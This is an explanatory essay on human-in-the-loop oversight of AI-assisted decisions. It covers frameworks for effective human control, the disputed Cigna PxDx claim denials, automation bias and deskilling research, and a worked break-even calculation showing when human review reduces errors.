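# Human-in-the-loop design: keeping people in control of AI-assisted decisions, and why oversight is harder to fund than automation

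## What does it mean for a person to control an AI-assisted decision?

Human-in-the-loop design means building an automated system so that a person takes part in its decisions. Usually, software produces an output, such as a suggested diagnosis, a credit score or a draft letter refusing an insurance claim, and a person accepts, changes or rejects it before it affects anyone. The hope is that the person will catch the software's mistakes. Hospitals, banks, insurers and armed forces all use versions of this design, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk.

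The reviewer is the person who checks an AI system's output. Human oversight is broader and includes all the work people do to monitor, check, correct or stop the system before, during or after it acts. Neither term implies that the checking succeeds. A reviewer can be formally responsible for a decision but lack the information, time, authority or motive to change it. This is nominal control, and an organisation chart does not distinguish it from real control.

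### In the loop, on the loop, after the fact

A human is in the loop when an AI output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. For example, a claims examiner is in the loop if each denial letter needs the examiner's signature before it goes out. A human is on the loop when the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, like a technician who supervises warehouse robots and has a stop button within reach. A person can also audit the AI's work afterward. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of AI agents for the research institute Data & Society, defines this post-hoc auditing as reviewing and correcting an agent's output and workings once the agent has finished.

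In practice, these arrangements differ in what happens when the reviewer does nothing. The decision waits if the reviewer is in the loop, but the AI's action goes ahead if the reviewer is on the loop. Under an audit, the action has already happened, and the reviewer can only reverse it (if it is reversible) or change how the system handles later cases. When a reviewer in the loop falls behind, a queue forms that managers notice, and the easiest way to clear it is to approve faster.

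The "loop" is a control engineer's term for a feedback circuit that repeatedly measures, compares and adjusts. Aviation engineers in the mid-twentieth century studied the pilot as one element of such a circuit, and called it man-in-the-loop simulation when a live pilot flew the simulator. The phrase later entered debates about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* distinguished weapons that fire only on a human command (in the loop), weapons that a person can override (on the loop), and weapons that operate without human command or override (out of the loop). In machine learning, the phrase has often referred to people who label examples or correct a model's outputs to improve the model. These people shape the next version of the system but may have no say over any particular decision.

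### Oversight and control

Policy documents use "oversight" and "control" almost interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, think this risks writing vague requirements into law, and they distinguish the two. They use "control" for operational and engineering work that takes place before or during a system's operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to avoid future ones. The automatic regulation of a fuel-injector pump is control, and it runs too fast for a person to take part. Liability for harm and the right to appeal an automated judgment to a human are both forms of oversight.

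The distinction between oversight and control is useful because oversight cannot prevent anything by itself. An anomaly detector that alerts a technician is useless unless the technician also has some control to operate. Manheim and Homewood use "oversight" more narrowly than usual, since the term normally covers control as well, but the point holds under either definition.

Manheim and Homewood are wary of assuming that a reviewer controls a decision just by signing it before it takes effect. If the reviewer's job is to approve what the computer has already settled, they see only "a veneer of human oversight" on an automated process. They accept that a human in the loop can provide effective control, but they want a substantive argument that it does so in the particular system as built. Their example of a factory line shows why calling a system "human-in-the-loop" is not enough. A quality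 inspector stands at the end of an automated line and rejects bad products. Management can describe this as an automated line with separate oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop, but the inspector does the same work either way. The inspector's control depends on being able to recognise a bad product and pull it off the line.

### What makes control real

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives probably the most usable account of what the inspector needs. It derives four conditions from the purpose of oversight, which it takes to be reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, they know about both the risk and the action, they can carry the action out, and they want to.

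Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A person overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions officer using software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections that the workplace ignores by default. An unattractive option, such as halting a whole production line, still counts.

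Epistemic access means that the reviewer knows what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge does not need to be perfect, only sufficient for the purpose.

Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it. Exhaustion, intoxication or boredom can remove it. If watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, the job itself removes that person's self-control. Automation bias, the related habit of accepting an automated recommendation despite available evidence to the contrary, can damage both self-control and knowledge.

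A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Someone who is unmotivated, or whose other duties conflict with reducing the risk, fails this condition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which combines co-design workshops with research on work design, adds that designers cannot stop a person with conflicting interests from reviewing badly, but that a motivating and satisfying job may make good intentions more likely.

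Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately do not specify how much of each condition a given job requires. The definition can therefore be used in both hospitals and factories, but two people could apply it to the same workplace and reach different conclusions.

They define moral responsibility as a combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. Some experimental evidence suggests that people in the role feel this connection between effective oversight and responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. This finding concerns how people perceive their position and doesn't show how well they would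 have performed.

An earlier account came out of the debate on autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in a 2018 paper on meaningful human control, asked when an autonomous system's behaviour counts as being under human control even though nobody is steering it at the time. They proposed two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. A weapon that cannot tell a surrendering soldier from a fighting one fails this, however many officers authorised its launch.
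- **Tracing.** It is possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who understands what the system can do and who appreciates their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Passi and Singh draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists test AI agents, which are systems that take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out with software tools. They name four components of effective oversight. Knowledge is a realistic understanding of the system's abilities, limits and typical failures. Observation is being able to see and interpret what the system is doing, including the intermediate steps. Control is being able to direct how it works, for instance by restricting which data it can reach. Intervention is stepping in to pause, redirect or undo the work in time. Intervention depends on the other components because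 a person with a pause button still needs to know when to press it. Yet they found that the builders of the agents they observed put most of their effort into intervention, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of what the agent has done.

The accounts line up roughly as follows.

| Requirement | Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
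|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can change the outcome | Causal power | Control, intervention | Partly, through tracking |
| Someone understands enough | Epistemic access | Knowledge, observation | Tracing |
| The reviewer can attend and follow through | Self-control | No separate component | No separate condition |
| The reviewer wants to prevent harm | Fitting intentions | No separate component | Partly: tracing asks for awareness of responsibility |
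| The system itself responds to the right reasons | No separate condition | Partly, through control | Tracking |

Accounts of human control agree that it requires power and understanding, but they disagree mainly about who must have them. Sterz and colleagues say the reviewer must. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a designer or commander who understands the system, so a well-built system could meet their standard without a reviewer. By the same standard, adding a reviewer does not fix software that fails to account for relevant facts, unless the reviewer can supply them.

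Passi and Singh leave attention and motive out of their list, although they recommend that organisations assign oversight only with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. Their separation of knowledge from observation suits long-running agents, where a person may understand the tool well but not know what it did in the last ten minutes. For a reviewer who faces thousands of similar cases, attention and motive seem likely to fail early, so the list from Sterz and colleagues is more useful.

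### A disputed signature: Cigna's PxDx denials

The US health insurer Cigna offers a well-documented test case, though the company disputes much of the story. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. The article was about a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis".

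Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which it considers each one medically necessary. When a bill arrives, software compares its codes with the list. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by the company, who signs the denial. The signature matters because insurance rules in many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

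According to documents ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of the doctors' time. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

The savings depended on speed. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it was cheaper to pay small bills than to review them. Before adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that the change would produce over 17,800 new denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Even at $200 each, conventional reviews of those denials would have cost around $3.6 million, more than the estimated saving.

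Cigna replies that PxDx merely matches codes and involves no artificial intelligence or algorithm, a position it repeated in its answer to the complaint against it (Cigna, 2025). Most programmers would call a code-matching rule an algorithm, but whatever the process is called, the question of control arises whenever a person signs off a machine's output. In an undated statement, Cigna says that it applies the process to about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through it. It also says that the review happens after treatment and so denies nobody care, and that doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, published by Becker's, relays the company's account that mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant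 to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

On paper, the medical directors had **causal power**. Cigna says they could approve a denial if they agreed with it, which implies that they could also decline. Whether this was a real option or a pseudo-option depends on what happened to a claim when a director refused to sign. Neither ProPublica's report nor Cigna's replies include how often directors refused. Dr. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that", and that individual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors. The directors'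 power to decline was weak because Cigna's staffing depended on their not using it.

Control fails most clearly on **epistemic access**, even by Cigna's own account. Former employees said that medical directors saw no patient records. Cigna's list of what the directors reviewed consists mainly of the codes and the policy, which the software had already compared. A doctor with that information could confirm that the codes did not match, but could not discover that the patient needed the test anyway.

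Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one such patient. His doctor ordered a vitamin D test for bone pain, and it confirmed a deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay the $350 for it. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer then read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. One case cannot show how common such errors were, and neither can appeals, because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

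**Self-control** requires that a person is not incapacitated, can keep their attention on the task and can direct their actions. Nobody has alleged that the doctors were incapacitated, but a doctor who signs once for a batch of 50 claims has no separate moment to decide about the thirty-seventh. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. If the figures from the internal spreadsheet are right, no doctor could have sustained attention to each claim at that volume. If Cigna is right that the timing is wrong, this part of the case weakens, and the true time per claim would matter a great deal.

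**Fitting intentions.** The evidence on intentions is thinner and more mixed. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled, which showed how fast they were clearing claims. ProPublica describes no similar score for catching wrongful denials. Cigna says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims, and that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it administers. Both accounts could be true, because a doctor who has no wish to harm patients and gets no bonus for denying claims may still conclude from a scorecard that the job is to keep up the pace.

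On ProPublica's account, the doctors' control was nominal. Even on Cigna's account, they lacked the one kind of information that would have let them contribute anything beyond what the software did. Cigna could fairly answer that they did not need it, because the policy restricts payment to listed diagnoses and the doctors only had to decide whether the claim met the policy. But that would make the decision clerical, and it is hard to see why a doctor should sign a clerical decision.

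The courts have not settled the matter. Six policyholders brought a proposed class action against Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) found no genuine dispute that three of the six had claims that never went through PxDx, which removed them from the challenge to that process. The court also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, but let claims continue for breach of fiduciary duty under the federal law on employee benefit plans and for unfair competition under California law. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that the judge relied on Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. These rulings concern whether the complaint is legally adequate and do not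 establish how the doctors worked.

A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 12 August dropped another plaintiff, leaving two. Twelve days later, in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked the court to let them argue over class certification from 29 October 2026 until March 2027. Earlier orders had set the trial for 30 November 2027. By August Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses were also testifying for a parallel case in Connecticut, so better evidence on how long the reviews took may still emerge.

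### The moral crumple zone

When Van Terheyden read his denial letter, he first suspected that the doctor who signed it had not taken much care, but that doctor had the least influence over how the process worked. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A moral crumple zone exists where people misattribute responsibility for an outcome to a human who had limited control over the automated system that produced it. The term comes from cars, whose front ends deform in a crash to protect the driver. As a summary by EPIC, a network of ethnographers, explains, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system's reputation, while the nearest human operator takes the blame.

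Elish developed the idea from accidents, among them the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control-room light showed only that the command to close it had been sent. The operators acted on what the panel showed and received much of the blame. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power but lacked epistemic access, so they did not meet the conditions for moral responsibility for that error.

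The Cigna doctors are a less clear example. A medical director who signs fifty denials without opening a file knows they are doing so. They may not be responsible for failing to spot van Terheyden's deficiency, which they had no means of seeing, but they seem to bear some responsibility for signing. Sterz and colleagues' definition allows for this, since several people can be responsible for the same risk, including whoever deployed the system. Legally, at least, the blame has not stopped at the doctors, since the defendants in the California case are Cigna companies.

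The risk is probably greater for individuals who use AI agents. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the software would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any point. Passi and Singh quote this as an example of making the user responsible. If users cannot follow what the agent is doing, the right to interrupt it mostly serves to put the blame on them when something goes wrong.

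### An invented insurer

Some of the questions about review are arithmetical, and it helps to have one set of numbers for them. Imagine an insurer whose AI recommends a decision, pay or refuse, on 100,000 claims a year. A reviewer examines every recommendation before it takes effect, so the human is in the loop. Call a decision wrong if a full and careful examination of the file would reverse it. The figures are invented, and three rates describe how the arrangement performs:

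- **The AI error rate, *p*,** is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Here *p* = 2%, so 2,000 recommendations a year are wrong and 98,000 are right.
- **The detection rate, *d*,** is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects. Here *d* = 50%.
- **The wrong-override rate, *f*,** is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. Here *f* = 2%.

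A reviewer who approves everything has *d* = 0 and *f* = 0. The insurer's decisions are then exactly those of the AI alone, so the reviewer's control is only nominal. The four conditions can be read as requirements for getting *d* well above zero while keeping *f* low.

Each review takes six minutes and a reviewer costs $40 an hour, so each claim costs $4 to review. Reviewing the year's 100,000 claims takes 10,000 hours, the work of five to six full-time reviewers, and costs $400,000. If reviewers spent 1.2 seconds signing off on each claim, all 100,000 would take about 33 hours and cost a little over $1,300.

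## Why do reviewers miss the errors they are there to catch?

The invented insurer's reviewers catch half of the AI's mistakes, but that rate isn't guaranteed. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were overlooking submarines. Psychologists have studied why people miss the things they are employed to notice ever since, and they have found several distinct causes. Distinguishing them matters because a cure for one may do nothing for another. Paying for closer attention, for example, might help a bored reviewer but not one who no longer knows how to do the task.

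### Believing the answer

Automation bias, or accepting the machine's answer too readily, produces two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit software for security flaws, gives the usual definitions. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, and an error of omission is missing a problem that the machine did not flag. An insurance reviewer who signs a refusal that the software wrongly recommended makes an error of commission. A reviewer who reads only the parts of a file that the software highlights, and so misses a crucial letter from the patient's doctor, makes an error of omission.

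The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

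Large language models might make the problem worse, since they can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from summer 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all had 20 hours of training in using and criticising AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about twice as large.

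The model is now old, but that matters little because the researchers planted the errors themselves. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, roughly 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some of the others presumably never saw the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped, only that it was not enough.

People may defer to a machine because they overlook signs of an error or because they consider the system a better judge than themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This tendency seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, and that junior trainees and non-specialists agree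 with wrong outputs more often. This is a problem for anyone designing a review process, because they often most want a second opinion on outputs that are hard to check.

**Complacency** occurs when reviewers stop looking for contradictory evidence because the system has been reliable. It differs from automation bias, in which they see the evidence but discount it. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They caught far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied. They did well when watching the gauges was their only task. Complacency therefore seems to arise when a system performs consistently and people have other work to do, as when a claims reviewer has a good AI and a long queue. *When Helpfulness Overrides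 Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a later review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which traced both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention.

A reviewer who has checked 500 correct recommendations has good reason to become somewhat complacent and spend less time on the next one. This becomes a problem when the system changes and the reviewer keeps checking it the same way.

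**Anchoring** can happen even if nobody trusts the machine. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although the number on the wheel was obviously irrelevant to the question. A reviewer who reads "refuse" before opening the file likewise starts from that answer and may not move far enough from it.

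*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions in pathology, found both anchoring and automation bias. Participants with more professional experience relied less on the AI, which made them less susceptible to bad advice but may also have led them to neglect good advice. Because anchoring depends on seeing an answer first, one remedy is to have reviewers judge the case before they see the AI's answer. The heart-sound experiment described below tested this, and the result was discouraging.

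### Waiting for something rare

Norman Mackworth, the psychologist who studied the air force's radar problem, had people watch a blank clock face for two hours. A pointer moved round it in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which they had to report. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Attention declines like this when signals are infrequent and unpredictable and the watcher has little else to do. It is mainly a danger for a person on the loop, like the warehouse technician with the stop button, and less of one for a claims reviewer, who has to make a decision every six minutes.

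Even people who are fresh and busy miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search for tools in cluttered images similar to airport X-rays. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. For the insurer, this would lower the detection rate *d*. It would probably lower the wrong-override rate *f* as well, since a reviewer who needs more convincing also changes fewer correct decisions.

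At the insurer's 2% error rate and ten claims an hour, a reviewer encounters an error about once every five hours. If the error rate fell to 0.2%, that would become once every 50 hours, less than once in a normal working week.

Experiments on AI advice usually include far more errors than this. In the mammography study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial the researchers corrupted half of the recommendations that one group could consult. Such experiments are therefore an unreliable guide to detection rates in ordinary work, and they probably overstate them, because people tend to look harder when they keep finding errors.

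### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about industrial plants that people still cite in debates about AI. Bainbridge wrote that designers regard human operators as unreliable, so they automate as much as they can and leave the rest to the operators. Operators are then usually responsible for checking that the automatic system is working properly and taking over when it is not.

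Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring, and cited Mackworth's research. An alarm can alert the operator to a fault, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Also, if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, then no person can check its decisions in real time. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

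Manual skills decline without use, and people more easily recall knowledge they use often, so an expert operator may be something like a beginner again after years of watching. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the situation calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge also noticed that the operators of the time relied on skills from their years of manual work, which a later generation would not have. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

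Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same irony applies to people who supervise AI agents. They describe experienced programmers who have become distant from the code they are supposed to review, and users who stop paying attention to an agent's permission prompts. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence on fading skills is early.

The best-known study of whether AI erodes professional skill is about colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared unaided examinations at four Polish centres in roughly the three months before and the three months after AI was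 introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations afterwards with the AI off. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, and the two periods differed in more than the presence of AI. The drop persisted after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but other differences could remain. The centres did almost twice as many procedures in the second period, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from the waiting list. The study also had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, says could significantly affect detection. Venet Osmani, a professor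 of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The doubt grows with another of the study's figures. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did *with* AI, which is also below their earlier unaided rate. Perhaps they had become less attentive even with the AI on, or the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were in more of a hurry. Three months also seems very quick for people with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose a skill. A change of habit, such as waiting for a box to appear on the screen, would fit the timing better. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI may make doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

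A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. For the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise disappeared after adjusting for which doctors did the examinations. The trial was not randomised, counted polyps rather than confirmed adenomas, and could have missed a small decline, but its results make a drop as large as the Polish one look unlikely for either group. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice remains plausible over a career, but the colonoscopy studies do not establish that skills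 decline within months.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated a system with a good record starting to fail, the situation a complacent reviewer is least ready for. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI's recommendation for each. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers validated it.

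The researchers had edited the recommendations so that the AI got worse with each set of ten recordings. It was correct on 90% of the first ten, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last set, they also paired the sound with the on-screen picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

With the AI's help, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. In the two middle blocks, where the AI was right 60% and 50% of the time, they did better than the AI but worse than participants who had not yet seen its answers. They were therefore catching some of the AI's errors but still doing worse than they could have done alone. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors there. Guessing at random between the two possible answers would have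 caught 50%.

Only six participants (12.5%) reported after the experiment that they had noticed the AI becoming less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, the figure rose to 37.5%.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their own. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to help people reject wrong recommendations, but it did not improve performance overall. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. The accuracy of their initial answers had not declined across the four blocks, so they could still hear the difference but then abandoned correct answers. Their confidence in those initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. This suggests that they doubted themselves when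 they disagreed with a supposedly excellent machine, though the researchers consider this explanation tentative.

This one experiment is not enough reason to give up on judging first. Earlier work cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that making people decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance. The heart-sound participants had no patient in front of them and little other information to check a recommendation against, and few real systems fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. But a slower decline would presumably be harder to notice, and a reviewer on a hospital ward would have more distractions.

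### Do people trust algorithms too little?

Other research suggests that people can trust a machine too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. Participants chose whether to tie their earnings to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's, often their own. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. If reviewers behave like this, the greater danger is that they will overrule a machine that is more accurate than they are, and training them to be more sceptical could do harm.

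Doctors sometimes fail to benefit from good advice. In a randomised trial of 50 physicians, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. The physicians with access may have failed to benefit because they distrusted the model or because they asked it clumsy questions.

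In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, one of the five cardiologists performed poorly without AI and did not improve with it, which the researchers took as a sign of resistance to changing old habits. Mahdavi (2026) found that cardiologists rejected an AI tool's advice at high and uneven rates, mostly because, they said, it could not take account of a patient's history and other illnesses. The tool did struggle with patients who had several conditions, so rejecting its advice was not necessarily a mistake.

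Participants in the heart-sound experiment must also have rejected some correct recommendations, because in the first block they were right 81% of the time and the AI 90%. Even if they had missed all of the AI's errors, they would have had to reject nearly 10% of its correct answers to score that low.

Differences in what participants had to do help reconcile the two lines of research. In the aversion experiments, participants saw how the model's forecasts turned out and then chose once whether to rely on it. A reviewer receives a recommendation with every case and may never find out whether it was right, so they may never see the errors that would put them off. In experiments without that kind of feedback, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that lay people gave *more* weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened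 when the alternative was their own judgement, and professional forecasters discounted the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate.

The same people can also trust an AI both too little and too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them revise their own. Physicians who were wrong failed to adopt the AI's correct answer 36% of the time, and physicians who were right abandoned their answer 35% of the time when the AI was wrong.

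The physicians' choices seemed to depend on whether the sources looked convincing. Physicians who saw no support for the AI's wrong answer kept their own right one in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported the wrong answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so this part of the study shows an association rather than a cause. Still, it suggests that telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or less, would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, whereas helping them tell good support from bad might reduce both.

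Reviewers are most likely to trust a system too little when they quickly see its mistakes, especially false alarms, which *Trusting the Tool* names as a common reason people stop using automation. Confident experts are also prone to this. Reviewers are most likely to trust a system too much when its output is hard to check, when they are junior or outside their own specialty, and when nobody tells them how the case turned out. Doctors who review insurance refusals often lack this feedback. Cigna expected few patients to appeal against a PxDx denial, so a doctor who signed a wrong one would usually never hear of it.

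## Does adding a human reviewer make decisions better?

Adding a human reviewer reduces wrong decisions only if the reviewer fixes more errors than they introduce. Reviewers who trust the AI too much miss its errors, and those who trust it too little replace some of its right answers with wrong ones.

### The break-even condition

Two kinds of error remain after a review. Wrong outputs make up a share *p* of all cases, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − *d* of them. Right outputs make up the other 1 − *p*, and the reviewer spoils a share *f* of those. Adding the two gives:

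final error rate = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Without review, the error rate is *p*. Review therefore helps only if:

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *f*

The left side is the share of cases the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share the reviewer changes from right to wrong. So more than half of the reviewer's changes have to be correct.

The invented insurer fails this test. Its AI makes 2,000 errors a year, and the reviewers catch 1,000 of them. But the reviewers also overturn 2% of the AI's 98,000 correct recommendations, which adds 1,960 errors. The insurer spends $400,000 on review and ends up with 2,960 wrong decisions, 48% more than the AI would have made alone.

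These reviewers spoil only one correct answer in 50, but the AI's correct answers outnumber its wrong ones by 49 to 1, so they spoil more answers than they fix. To break even, they would have to halve their wrong-override rate to about 1% or catch 98% of the AI's errors. They would also break even with a less accurate AI. Rearranging the condition gives a break-even error rate of *f* / (*d* + *f*), which is about 3.8% for these reviewers. The table shows the effect they would have on 100,000 decisions by better and worse AIs.

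| AI error rate | Errors without review | Errors missed | Right answers spoiled | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 500 | 1,980 | 2,480 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,960 | 2,960 |
| 4% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 1,920 | 3,920 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,800 | 6,800 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 11,600 |

The calculation assumes that a reviewer who catches an error also corrects it. This is safe when the only options are to pay or refuse, but a doctor can spot a wrong diagnosis and replace it with another wrong one. The calculation also assumes that *d* and *f* stay constant as the AI improves. Both would probably fall as errors became rarer, so the true break-even point could be higher or lower than 3.8%.

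The most important assumption is probably that all errors are equally harmful. If they aren't, we have to multiply each side of the condition by the average harm of the errors on that side. The insurer's reviewers introduce 1.96 errors for each one they fix, so review does more good than harm if the errors they fix are, on average, at least twice as bad as the ones they introduce. That threshold seems easy to meet if they mostly fix wrongful refusals of necessary treatment and mostly introduce payments that the policy doesn't cover. If they mostly do the reverse, review is even worse than it looks from the error count.

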